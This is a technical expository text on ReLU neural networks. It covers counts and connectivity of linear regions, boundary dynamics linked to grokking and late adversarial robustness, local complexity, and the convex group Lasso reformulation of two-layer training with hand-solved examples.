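The one-layer formula is within the spread of the measurements every time, while the count from the folding construction is nearly 70,000 times too high at four layers. The formula is less accurate for very narrow networks, where four layers of four neurons averaged 448 regions, compared with 2,517 for one layer of 16. This is not surprising, because Hanin and Rolnick's argument assumes wide layers. The clustering task was easy and the training short, so the memorisation experiments are better evidence that a hard task does not produce exponentially many regions either.

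### How the regions connect

Gaines and Bi focused less on the total number of regions than on the connectivity graph, which has a node for each region and an edge between any two regions that share a side. They give a short proof that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average. Each side belongs to two regions, so it is enough to show that the number of sides is at most d times the number of regions.

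Suppose we add a neuron to the last layer. Each flat piece of its boundary cuts one region in two, so the number of new regions equals the number of pieces. Each piece is also a new side. The boundary also cuts some existing sides in two, exactly where two of its pieces meet. The boundary has the same kind of structure in d − 1 dimensions, so by the same theorem it has at most d − 1 of these meeting places per piece. The neuron therefore adds at most 1 + (d − 1) = d sides per new region. In the earlier example of a ring around a triangle, six segments meet at six corners and add six regions and twelve sides, exactly two sides per region.

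The average number of neighbours approaches the limit quickly. It was 7.85 in the networks with 624,000 regions, where the limit is 8. Most regions had slightly fewer than 2d neighbours, and a minority had many more.

The diameter of the graph is the number of boundaries crossed on the shortest route between the two regions that are furthest apart. With one layer of m neurons it is at most m, because a straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once. The line passes through up to m + 1 first-layer regions, and within each one the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the line crosses each of them at most once per region. Repeating this argument for l layers gives a bound of (m + 1)ˡ, whatever the number of inputs.

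For four layers of 16 neurons, the bound on the diameter is 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimate about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five, even though the fifth input raises the number of regions to five million. These estimates seem too high, since the same method gives 22.5 for a single layer of 16, where the true value cannot exceed 16. The four-layer networks have 64 neurons, so even the longest route crosses roughly one boundary per neuron. If a network folded its input heavily, routes would have to cross the same neuron's boundary many times, so the diameters are further evidence that trained networks fold very little.

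Gaines and Bi also looked at where the training data lie. They used three networks:

- a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons that predicts California house prices,
- the last three layers of an MNIST network, which read a five-dimensional hidden representation,
- the last two hidden layers of a network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, which read a ten-dimensional one.

In all three, the regions that contained training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours. Sampling could account for part of this, because a data point is more likely to land in a large region, and large regions may have more sides. But when Gaines and Bi recounted the MNIST regions after every pass through the data, they saw regions with many neighbours gradually gather around the data, so training seems to contribute too. They do not yet have an explanation.

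Gaines and Bi also found that, in the two classifiers, regions with data extended to infinity more often than regions in general, while in the house-price network they did so less often. They suggest that a classifier needs most of its boundaries between the classes, which leaves the data in the outer regions, whereas a regression network has to bend near the data points to fit their values.

### Why a complete list is out of reach

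Gaines and Bi's method, which lists regions by moving from each one to its neighbours, handled five million regions. They had to stop at eight million for the house-price and CIFAR10 networks, although these had only eight and ten inputs.

A faster algorithm would not help much, because there can be too many regions. *On polytopes*, a forum post by Vaintrob, considers the simplest layer, which applies a ReLU to each of its d input coordinates separately. Two inputs are in the same region only if their signs match in every coordinate, so there are 2ᵈ regions. For an image of 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶. Some published algorithms take time proportional to the number of regions, but Vaintrob objects that calling them efficient is misleading when that number is exponential.

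Counting regions without listing them can also be hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems for which nobody expects one. The formula for one layer does not apply to the hard cases because it requires general position. For example, suppose a network has three inputs and its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₁ − x₃). Three hyperplanes in general position would make eight regions, but these make only six, one for each ordering of the three numbers, because x₁ > x₂, x₂ > x₃ and x₃ > x₁ cannot all hold. With more inputs and neurons for only some pairs, the count depends on which pairs have a neuron, and no simple formula covers every case.

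Stargalla and colleagues show that it is hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region. It is also hard to estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. These results concern worst-case weights, though, and the table above shows that a simple formula can do well on trained networks.

The n examples in a data set lie in at most n regions, and almost all of the 10²³⁶ regions contain no image anyone will ever see. Researchers who study training therefore measure the boundaries near the data.

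### When a boundary passes over a training example

As the weights change, boundaries move, and some pass over training examples. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, isolate this effect in a network with one hidden layer by fixing the weights at random values and training only the biases, so the boundaries can shift but not rotate.

Suppose neuron i has outer weight αᵢ. A small increase in its bias changes the output by αᵢ times the increase at inputs where the neuron is on, and has no effect elsewhere. As long as no neuron switches on or off at any training example, the outputs on the training data are linear in the biases. Training is then ordinary least squares, with the activation patterns as the features. When a neuron's boundary passes over an example, the features change, and so does the least-squares problem.

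Chaudhari and Moura prove that the fraction of neurons that switch goes to zero as the network gets wider. In the limit, training is equivalent to a single least-squares fit on the activation patterns produced by the random weights. In their experiments, switches noticeably affect training only in narrower networks. Full training also tilts the boundaries, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but Patel and Montúfar describe the same contrast in that setting. The regions near the data hardly change while the weights stay close to their starting values, but they can move a great deal when the weights change more. According to *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), how and when activation patterns stabilize in general is still an open question.

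### Boundaries that leave the data late in training

The most striking evidence of large boundary movements comes from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Humayun and colleagues argue that this happens when boundaries move away from the data.

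They measured the density of boundaries around an input by taking a small step forwards and backwards along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. They counted the neurons that were on at some of the resulting 50 points and off at others. In the first layer, this count is exactly the number of hyperplanes that cut through the shape whose corners are those points. In later layers it is approximate because earlier layers distort the shape, but the distortion was small for the step sizes they used. They averaged the result over about a thousand training examples and did the same for test examples and random points.

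In most networks, the density fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the last fall began after about 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. The last fall also appeared around random points, so the region boundaries had to be gathering somewhere else. Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on a plane through three training images. Late in training, large regions surrounded the images, and the region boundaries crowded around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

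In many of these networks, accuracy on ordinary test images had stopped improving long before, but accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause a mistake, improved late. ResNet18, a standard image network, began to resist them after about 10,000 steps of training on CIFAR10, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on them was almost as high as on unmodified images. The final fall in density always came before the late improvement. A larger training set made the improvement come earlier, and adding more randomly labelled examples, which the network can only memorise, delayed it.

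The word "always" in the title is too strong for the paper's own results. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's totals across a batch of examples, removed the late robustness or greatly delayed it. Humayun and colleagues argue that the technique keeps boundaries close to the data. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection, the density kept rising, with no final fall.

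Ordinary grokking isn't guaranteed either. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks of depth 2 generalised late, but none of the five at depth 4 did so within 400,000 steps. At depth 8, with a form of normalisation and connections that skip layers, three of five did. Training for longer is therefore not a reliable way to get a network to generalise. These results don't refute Humayun and colleagues, who would look for delayed robustness where delayed generalisation is absent.

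It is also unclear whether the movement of boundaries causes the improvement. The two occur together, and batch normalisation suppresses both, but it also changes much else about training. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why the density rises and then falls, or why the boundaries move so late.

This is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's stable counts, because they counted regions across whole planes, and boundaries can move away from the data without changing the total. Their MNIST runs may also have been too short to show the last phase, since twenty passes through 60,000 images in their usual batches of 128 is about 9,400 steps.

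### Local complexity

Patel and Montúfar developed a theory to explain these observations. Their local complexity measures the density of boundaries near the data. They shift the boundaries slightly at random by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias. The density at an input is the expected area of boundary inside a small ball around it, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks to a point. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution.

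They show that each neuron contributes approximately the average of

(steepness of its total at x) × (density of the noise at the shift that would put a boundary at x),

counting only inputs at which the neuron can affect the output. For a single neuron max(0, wx), the density of boundaries at x is

|w| / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−w²x² / 2σ²).

With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 4.0 at the kink and 0.54 at a distance of 0.2. It integrates to 1 over the whole line because the neuron has one kink, which the noise spreads out.

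Patel and Montúfar prove three results that are relevant to late robustness. The first concerns the local rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions in which its totals can change when the input moves slightly, averaged over the data. They show that

local complexity ≤ d × C × G × (sum over layers of √local rank),

where C = 1/(σ√(2π)) and G is an upper limit on the steepness of any neuron. If a network's layers respond to only a few directions of the input, and its neurons are not too steep, there cannot be many boundaries near the data.

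Another theorem shows that low local complexity implies low total variation, up to some correction terms. Total variation here means the average steepness of the network's output over the data. But the bound weakens as the later layers become steeper, and Patel and Montúfar observed cases where this complicated the relationship during training.

The link from total variation to robustness is a theorem only for a network with one input. Take a classifier of this kind that assigns one class to positive outputs and the other to negative outputs, and whose output at some point is more than γ. For an adversarial example to exist within distance ε of that point, the output would have to fall by more than γ over that distance. This would push the total variation, which is the average slope over the data, above a known threshold, so a network with total variation below the threshold has no such adversarial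 example. The argument fails with many inputs because the output could drop steeply along a narrow path that contributes almost nothing to the average.

The evidence connecting few boundaries to robustness in realistic networks is empirical. Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images and saw local complexity and total variation fall late in training while robustness rose. In another experiment, a network learned a map between two Gaussian distributions, and its local rank and local complexity fell together. Local rank behaved in more complicated ways on other data sets.

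Weight decay may be one reason local complexity falls. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a power of the representation cost, the smallest total size of weights that can compute the network's function. Rescaling a neuron's inner and outer weights changes the local complexity but not the function, so this bound is informative only for weights near that minimum. In their experiments, networks with stronger weight decay typically ended up with lower local complexity. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay could make the final fall come either earlier or later. Patel and Montúfar say that a detailed account of how local complexity changes during training is an open problem.

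### Region density as a rough measure of curvature

Vaintrob accepts these measurements but thinks the density of regions is an indirect measure of how sharply the network's function bends. In the same way, someone who draws a curve out of straight segments needs more of them where the curve bends sharply. The exact position of each joint is mostly arbitrary, but the density of joints roughly follows the curvature.

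Vaintrob illustrates the point with small magnets glued to a loose trampoline, some facing up and some down, with neighbours usually facing the same way. When someone switches on a large magnet underneath, each small magnet first makes a bump or dip, so the surface curves most around the magnets. As the tension spreads, areas with the same polarity become flat plateaus, and the curvature moves to their edges. Humayun and colleagues found the same sequence in the density of regions, which is highest first around training examples and later at the boundaries between classes. Vaintrob does not claim that the two processes obey the same equations, but the analogy lets us describe the finding without mentioning regions.

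Some of the evidence from Humayun and colleagues supports this reading. They saw similar dynamics in networks that use GELU, a smooth activation function like Swish. These networks have no linear regions, so the method must have been counting places where a neuron's total changes sign, which is near where a GELU bends most. They also give a small example in which regions are denser where the target function curves.

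Density does not measure curvature, however, because it ignores how much the slope changes at each boundary. For example, the function max(0, x) has one kink, where the slope increases by 1. Replacing it with ten neurons whose kinks are evenly spaced from −0.01 to 0.01, each with an outer weight of 1/10, creates ten boundaries instead of one. Yet the output changes by less than 0.003 anywhere, and the total change in slope is still 1. Patel and Montúfar's measure has the same limitation, since a neuron's outer weight does not appear in its contribution to the measure. In trained networks, Sattelberg and colleagues could group linear regions into clusters while preserving much of the network's accuracy, and they concluded that the number of regions is an imperfect guide to complexity.

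Robustness depends only on the function, so splitting one kink into ten can hardly affect it. The density of regions therefore matters in its own right only if it reveals something about training or the network's internal workings that the shape of the function does not. One could test this by tracking both the density of boundaries near the data and the average change in the output's gradient over a small fixed distance as a network trains. If the change in gradient predicts the onset of late robustness as well as the density of boundaries does, counting regions adds nothing. Vaintrob suspects that region statistics also depend on the directions that individual neurons happen to use, which a geometric measure of curvature would ignore. That dependence would be a reason to keep counting regions if it helped predict how a network behaves on new data.

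## Training a two-layer network as a convex problem

We find the regions of a trained network by fixing the weights and varying the input, whereas training fixes the examples and varies the weights. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) uses this second view to prove that the training problem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay has the same optimal value as a convex problem of finite size. Solving the convex problem also gives the weights of an optimal network.

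The network has m neurons with inner weights wⱼ and outer weights αⱼ and, for now, no biases. As in the first section, the training objective is half the squared error plus weight decay of strength β > 0.

### Patterns and chambers

For a neuron with weights w and a training point x, the equation w·x = 0 defines a hyperplane in weight space that passes through the origin and is perpendicular to x. The neuron is on for x if w lies on the positive side of this hyperplane. A set of n training points gives up to n such hyperplanes, which cut weight space into cones.

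As long as w stays inside one cone, the neuron is on for the same training points. The list of those points is the neuron's arrangement pattern, and the cone is that pattern's activation chamber. Some papers, including *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025), call this list an activation pattern, a term that can also mean the list of neurons that are on for one input.

We can write a pattern as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each training point that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. If X holds one training point per row, the neuron's totals on the training data are Xw. For every w in the chamber of D,

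max(0, Xw) = DXw,

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. Within a chamber, then, the neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights. The chamber itself consists of all w with (2D − I)Xw ≥ 0, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by 2D − I flips the sign of the totals that should be negative, so the condition asks for every total to have the right sign.

Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, work through the training points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). For w = (w₁, w₂), the three totals are 2(w₁ + w₂), 3(w₁ + w₂) and w₁. The first two change sign together, so there are only two distinct lines in weight space, and they make four chambers:

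| Training points that are on | Diagonal of D | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1, 1, 1 | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ 0 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 3) | 1, 1, 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≥ 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 0 |

Three points have eight conceivable patterns. The four missing ones would all separate (2, 2) from (3, 3), which is impossible without a bias because both points lie on the same ray from the origin.

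A bias makes the separation possible. With weights (1, 1) and bias −5, the totals are −1, 1 and −4, so the unit is on only for (3, 3). To include biases in the theory, we add an input that always equals 1. The bias is then the weight on that input, and weight decay applies to it as to the others. With a bias, all eight patterns occur, because the three points do not lie on one line, so a line can split them in any way.

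The number of patterns, P, depends only on the data. Ergen and Pilanci stress that P counts the patterns of a single neuron. A brute-force search would have to choose a pattern for each of the m neurons, with up to Pᵐ combinations. The convex problem avoids this search by giving each pattern its own variables, and the penalty determines which patterns the network uses.

### From weight decay to an l1 penalty

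The derivation begins with the rescaling from the first section, which changes a neuron's penalty but not its output. Since (‖w‖ − |α|)² cannot be negative,

½(‖w‖² + α²) ≥ ‖w‖ |α|,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The two sides are equal exactly when ‖w‖ = |α|. Every neuron in an optimal network must therefore be balanced, with inner weights whose length equals the size of its outer weight. Otherwise, rescaling it would lower the penalty for free.

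After balancing, neuron j costs β‖wⱼ‖|αⱼ|. We now write each neuron as a unit vector uⱼ, which gives the direction of its inner weights, and a single number aⱼ = αⱼ‖wⱼ‖. Training becomes

minimise ½‖Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) − y‖² + β Σⱼ |aⱼ|,

over all numbers aⱼ and unit vectors uⱼ. If the directions were fixed, this would be the ordinary Lasso, with one feature for each neuron. All the remaining difficulty is in choosing the directions.

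### A limit on every possible neuron

The next step is to take the dual. Let z be the list of the network's predictions on the training data, so that z = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ). We attach a multiplier to each training point and collect the multipliers in a vector λ. They can have either sign because the constraints are equations. The Lagrangian is

½‖z − y‖² + λ·z + Σⱼ (β|aⱼ| − aⱼ λ·max(0, Xuⱼ)).

The first two terms are smallest at z = y − λ, where they equal λ·y − ½‖λ‖². Each term in the sum has a minimum of zero if |λ·max(0, Xuⱼ)| is at most β. If it is larger, the term falls without limit as aⱼ grows, and the bound is useless. A network may point its neurons in any direction, so a bound that covers all networks needs this condition for every unit vector. The dual problem is therefore

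maximise λ·y − ½‖λ‖² subject to |λ·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every unit vector u.

Its value is a lower bound on the training objective at any width.

When the bound is exact, the best λ equals y − z, the errors that remain after training. The constraint then limits how closely the outputs of any possible neuron can line up with those errors. If a neuron exceeded the limit, adding it to the network with a small weight would reduce the squared error by more than it increased the penalty. Zeger and Pilanci point out that the constraints that hold with equality identify the neurons that can appear in the optimal network.

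### From infinitely many constraints to finitely many

The infinitely many unit vectors fall into finitely many chambers. Within the chamber of Dᵢ, we can replace max(0, Xu) with DᵢXu. The constraint then requires the largest value of λ·DᵢXu, over all u of length at most 1 in the chamber, to be at most β. A second constraint requires the same for −λ.

Finding that largest value is a convex problem, because it maximises a linear function over a convex set. Its own dual has no gap, and it expresses the largest value as the minimum of

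‖Xᵀ(Dᵢλ + (2Dᵢ − I)τ)‖

over all vectors τ with no negative entries, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X. The constraint for the chamber therefore holds if we can find one τᵢ ≥ 0 that brings this length down to β or less. This leaves 2P conditions, one for each pattern and sign.

We can now take the dual of this finite problem. For each condition we introduce a vector vᵢ and add the term

β‖vᵢ‖ − vᵢ·Xᵀ(Dᵢλ + (2Dᵢ − I)τᵢ).

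Two maximisations finish the derivation. The maximum over τᵢ ≥ 0 is finite only if (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0, so vᵢ must lie in the chamber of its pattern Dᵢ. Maximising over λ turns the terms containing λ into half the squared error of a linear model. This step has no duality gap either, since λ = 0 and τᵢ = 0 satisfy all 2P conditions strictly whenever β is positive.

### The group Lasso program

The result has two blocks of variables for each pattern, vᵢ⁺ for neurons with positive outer weights and vᵢ⁻ for those with negative ones:

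minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ⁺‖ + ‖vᵢ⁻‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ⁺ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ⁻ ≥ 0 for every i.

This is a group Lasso in which each block must stay in its own chamber.

Each nonzero block v gives one neuron of the network:

w = v/√‖v‖, with α = √‖v‖ for a positive block and α = −√‖v‖ for a negative one.

The neuron is balanced, and αw equals v or −v. Because v lies in the chamber of its pattern, the ReLU is on for exactly the training points that D selects, except possibly where the total is zero, and there its state doesn't affect the output. The network therefore makes the same predictions as the convex program. The penalties are also equal, since (β/2)(‖v‖ + ‖v‖) = β‖v‖.

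The value of the convex program is a lower bound on the training objective, and the recovered network reaches that bound, so no other network can achieve a lower value.

Pilanci and Ergen's theorem requires m ≥ m*, where m* is the number of neurons needed to hold all the nonzero blocks. If the convex program has several solutions, we can use the one with the fewest nonzero blocks. In *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) use Carathéodory's theorem to show that m* is at most n + 1. By this theorem, a weighted average of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. Here each point is the list of outputs that one neuron produces on the n training examples. A network narrower than m* may be unable to reach the convex optimum, which is then only a lower bound.

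The theorem holds for any convex loss, not only the squared error. Ergen and Pilanci extend it to leaky ReLUs by replacing the zeros in D with the slope for negative totals, as in the formula for the local linear model. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci derive a similar program for networks with several outputs in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), but they penalise the squared l1 norm of each neuron's outer weights instead of the usual sum of squares. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies the two-layer program to learning from preferences, where the data record which of two answers people prefer.

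### Why neurons in one chamber can merge

Mishkin and colleagues also give a shorter proof that does not need duality. They rescale each neuron so that its outer weight is 1 or −1, which makes the penalty β times the sum of the lengths of the inner weights. Suppose two neurons with inner weights w and w′ lie in the same chamber and both have outer weight 1. The chamber is a convex cone, so it also contains w + w′, and

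max(0, Xw) + max(0, Xw′) = DXw + DXw′ = max(0, X(w + w′)).

One neuron with weights w + w′ therefore gives the same predictions on the training data as the original two. The length of w + w′ is at most ‖w‖ + ‖w′‖, and is strictly less unless w and w′ point in the same direction. Merging two neurons that point in different directions lowers the penalty without changing the error, so an optimal network cannot contain such a pair. It needs at most one neuron for each chamber and each sign of the outer weight. Choosing the best vector for each of these is the group Lasso program.

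The merger preserves the outputs only on the training data. For an input between the training points, one of the neurons w and w′ may be on while the other is off, and the merged neuron's output can differ from the pair's. Weight decay therefore affects the network's outputs on new inputs even when the training predictions stay the same.

Two neurons whose outer weights have opposite signs can't always be merged into one. In the three-point example, w = (1, 4) and w′ = (3, 1) both lie in the chamber where all points are on. If their outer weights are 1 and −1, their combined outputs are 2, 3 and −2. A single neuron can't produce these outputs, because its nonzero outputs all have the same sign as its outer weight. This is why the convex program needs two blocks for each pattern.

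Wang and colleagues describe the complete set of optimal networks. We can get every one from a solution of the convex program by reordering neurons and splitting them into copies that point in the same direction. To split a neuron, we multiply both w and α by √γ₁ in the first copy, √γ₂ in the second and so on, where the γs are nonnegative and add up to 1. This leaves the output and the penalty unchanged.

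They illustrate this with the training points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. There are six patterns and hence twelve blocks, but the solution has only one nonzero block, (0.86, −0.79), which is on for the first and third points. They also trained a network of five neurons on the same data by gradient descent. In both of the runs they plotted, the products αw of all five neurons lay on the line segment from the origin to this block. Someone inspecting the neurons individually would count five, although a single neuron could compute the same function.

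### A network solved by hand

With one input per example, we can solve the program by hand. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, the targets 1 and 2, and β = 0.1, with no bias.

A weight vector is now a single number w, and both training points switch the neuron at w = 0. If w is positive, the neuron is on for the input 1 only, and if w is negative, it is on for −1 only. (Counting a total of exactly zero as on would add a pattern with both points on, but only w = 0 produces it. Mishkin and colleagues prove that a degenerate chamber like this always lies inside a full-sized one, so the program can leave it out.)

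Both targets are positive, so blocks with negative outer weights would increase the error as well as the penalty, and they must be zero. Let p ≥ 0 be the remaining block for the positive chamber and q ≤ 0 the one for the negative chamber. Their predictions for the two examples are p and −q, and the program becomes

minimise ½(p − 1)² + ½(−q − 2)² + β(p − q).

The two variables do not interact. Setting the derivatives to zero gives p = 1 − β = 0.9 and q = −(2 − β) = −1.9.

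To recover the neurons, we divide each block by the square root of its length:

- The block 0.9 gives w = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and α ≈ 0.949.
- The block −1.9 gives w = −√1.9 ≈ −1.378 and α ≈ 1.378.

The network is f(x) = 0.949 max(0, 0.949x) + 1.378 max(0, −1.378x), which predicts 0.9 and 1.9 for the two examples, each 0.1 below its target. The squared errors contribute 0.01 to the objective and the penalty 0.28, for a total of 0.29.

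The dual confirms that this is the best possible value. A unit vector in one dimension is either 1 or −1, so the constraints on λ are |λ₁| ≤ 0.1 and |λ₂| ≤ 0.1. Choosing λ = (0.1, 0.1), the two remaining errors, gives a lower bound of

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.29.

The example also shows why width matters. Here m* is 2. A single neuron can be on for only one of the inputs, so the best it can do is fit the second data point and predict 0 for the first. This gives an objective of 0.5 + 0.195 = 0.695, far above the convex optimum.

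As β increases, both blocks shrink by the same amount. The first is 1 − β until β reaches 1, where it becomes zero and its neuron vanishes. From that point the network predicts 0 for the input 1. Its prediction for the input −1 is 1 at β = 1, and the second neuron vanishes at β = 2. The absolute-value penalty in the first section had the same effect, although the penalty here is on squared weights.

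*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) gives the general solution for one-dimensional inputs without a bias. For the positive inputs, the formula takes the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, moves it towards zero by β without crossing zero, and divides it by the sum of the xᵢ². If the result is above zero, it is the positive chamber's block. If it is below zero, the block has the same size but a negative outer weight. The formula for the negative inputs has the same form. A chamber's neurons therefore vanish once β reaches the absolute value of that chamber's sum of products. In the two-point example these sums are 1 and −2, so the thresholds are 1 and 2.

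Eshima and Yamada also describe how much the optimal weights can vary. With exactly two neurons, the example has two optimal networks, which differ only in the order of the neurons. A third neuron allows a gradual move from one to the other by repeatedly splitting a neuron and shifting its weight to the spare one. For larger m, the set of optimal weights has m − 2 dimensions, compared with 2m − 2 without weight decay. Weight decay removes one degree of freedom per neuron, the choice of scale, but neurons can still be split. All these networks compute the same function, so the individual weights are less informative about the solution than the blocks are.

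### Reading the network as a sum of linear models

Pilanci and Ergen describe ReLU networks as equivalent to "sparse mixtures of linear models". Each pattern has a linear model, cᵢ = vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻, that acts on the training points that are on in that pattern. In the hand-solved case, for example, one linear model predicts for the input 1 and another for the input −1.

It fits less well when patterns overlap. For the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), number the patterns in the order of the table. The predictions are

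- (2, 2)·(c₁ + c₂) for the first point,
- (3, 3)·(c₁ + c₂) for the second,
- (1, 0)·(c₁ + c₃) for the third.

Ergen and Pilanci say that c₂ is responsible for the predictions on the first two points. But c₁ acts on all three points, so it also contributes to those two predictions unless it is zero.

The overlap can persist at the optimum. Consider the training points (4, −1), (0, 1) and (−4, −1), with targets 2.7, 1.6 and 2.7 and β = 0.5. The optimal network has two neurons:

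f(x) = max(0, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂) + max(0, −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂).

The first neuron is on for the first two points, and the second neuron is on for the last two. The predictions are 2.6, 1.2 and 2.6, so the remaining errors are λ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.1).

For any unit weight vector in the chamber of Dᵢ, the inner product between the neuron's outputs and the errors is at most ‖XᵀDᵢλ‖ in absolute value. The data have six chambers, and this norm is 0.5 for the two that the network uses and at most 0.42 for the other four. None exceeds β, so λ satisfies the dual constraints. The resulting dual bound is 1.09, which equals the network's objective, so the network is optimal.

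Both neurons are on for the middle point, and each contributes 0.6 to the prediction of 1.2. Their coefficients for x₁ are 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel, so the local linear model there is 1.2x₂ and does not depend on x₁. If we read either block alone as the model for this point, we would wrongly conclude that x₁ matters a great deal.

The network therefore builds its local linear models from these blocks. In this example, the lines where the two neurons switch divide the input space into four regions. The local model is the sum of both blocks in one region, a single block in each of two others, and zero in the fourth. "Mixture" is slightly misleading here, since in statistics it usually means a weighted average, and the active blocks are added together.

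A pattern also specifies only whether a neuron is on at each training point. For a new input x, a neuron is on if w·x is positive, which depends on where w lies within its chamber. Computing the prediction therefore requires the values of the nonzero blocks as well as a list of which blocks are nonzero. In the example, the input (1, 1) gives totals of 1.4 and −0.2, so only the first neuron is on and the prediction is 1.4.

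A sparse solution can still be hard to interpret. The number of nonzero blocks need not exceed n + 1, which can be tiny compared with the number of patterns. But this could still mean about one linear model per training example, as in the hand-solved case, where two examples needed two neurons. A description of that length would be no easier to understand than the data. The theorem is more useful to a reader when a solution has few blocks compared with the number of examples, which depends on the data and β.

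### Earlier convex formulations

Researchers knew before 2020 that very wide networks lead to convex problems. Zeger and Pilanci trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, analysed how well such networks generalise. In both papers, the hidden layer contains every possible neuron, so training only has to choose the outer weights, with an l1 penalty to keep most of them at zero. The problem is convex because the predictions are linear in the outer weights, but it has infinitely many unknowns. Bengio and colleagues therefore started with an empty layer, repeatedly added the neuron that would improve the objective most, and refitted the outer weights after each addition. For the hinge loss, a common classification loss, this reaches a global optimum in at most n + 1 steps if every search finds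 the best neuron. The search is not convex, however, and Bach concludes that the infinite problem can be solved only if there is an efficient way to find each new neuron.

Pilanci and Ergen's dual constraint involves a difficult search for the unit vector u whose outputs max(0, Xu) line up best with the current errors. Their contribution was to split this search by chamber. The search is convex inside each chamber, and there are finitely many chambers. Bengio and colleagues had already shown that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons, so Ergen and Pilanci's criticism that the earlier results don't apply to networks of finite width is not quite fair. The advance was to replace a search that nobody knew how to carry out efficiently with an explicit finite program.

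Another approach, which Zeger and Pilanci attribute to Haeffele and Vidal, treats the network's predictions as the unknowns. The penalty on a list of predictions is the smallest weight penalty of any network that produces it. This makes the problem convex and finite, but in general there is no practical way to compute the penalty. For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, the group Lasso program can compute it if the list of chambers is short enough to write down.

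## The cost of the convex problem and its relation to gradient descent

The group Lasso program has two blocks of variables for each arrangement pattern, so its size depends on P, the number of patterns in the data. Pilanci and Ergen use a classical bound:

P ≤ 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)].

Here n is the number of training points and r is the rank of X, the number of independent directions in the data. Any part of w perpendicular to every training point doesn't affect the totals, so we can count chambers in r dimensions.

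The bound follows from the formula for the regions of a single hidden layer. For any one training point x, the weight vectors with w·x = 1 form a flat slice of r − 1 dimensions. The other n − 1 points cut this slice with hyperplanes that need not share a point. These make at most C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1) regions, one for each chamber in which the neuron is on for x. Reversing the sign of w gives the chambers in which it is off, which doubles the count. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example reach the bound of 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

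### How the cost grows with the rank

A hundred points of rank 3 have at most 9,902 patterns, and at rank 10 the bound is about 3.8 trillion. Adding a bias raises the rank by at most 1, but going from rank 3 to rank 4 increases the bound to 323,600.

The program has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities. For 100 points with three inputs each, this comes to about 59,000 variables and two million inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen show that a standard solver takes at most on the order of d³r³(n/r)³ʳ steps. For any fixed rank r, this bound is polynomial in n, with degree 3r. Doubling the number of points therefore multiplies it by 8ʳ, which is 512 at rank 3 and more than a billion at rank 10.

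Image networks often have low rank by design. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels has nine inputs regardless of image size, so the matrix of image patches has rank at most 9. Ergen and Pilanci conclude that finding the best network with one layer of such filters takes polynomial time, although their bound still grows as n²⁷.

### Which training problems are hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with two inputs. This is compatible with Pilanci and Ergen's result, even though two inputs and a bias give a rank of at most 3, because Froese and Hertrich consider a different problem. They fix the number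 of neurons at some k below n, leave out weight decay, and ask whether any such network reaches a given training error.

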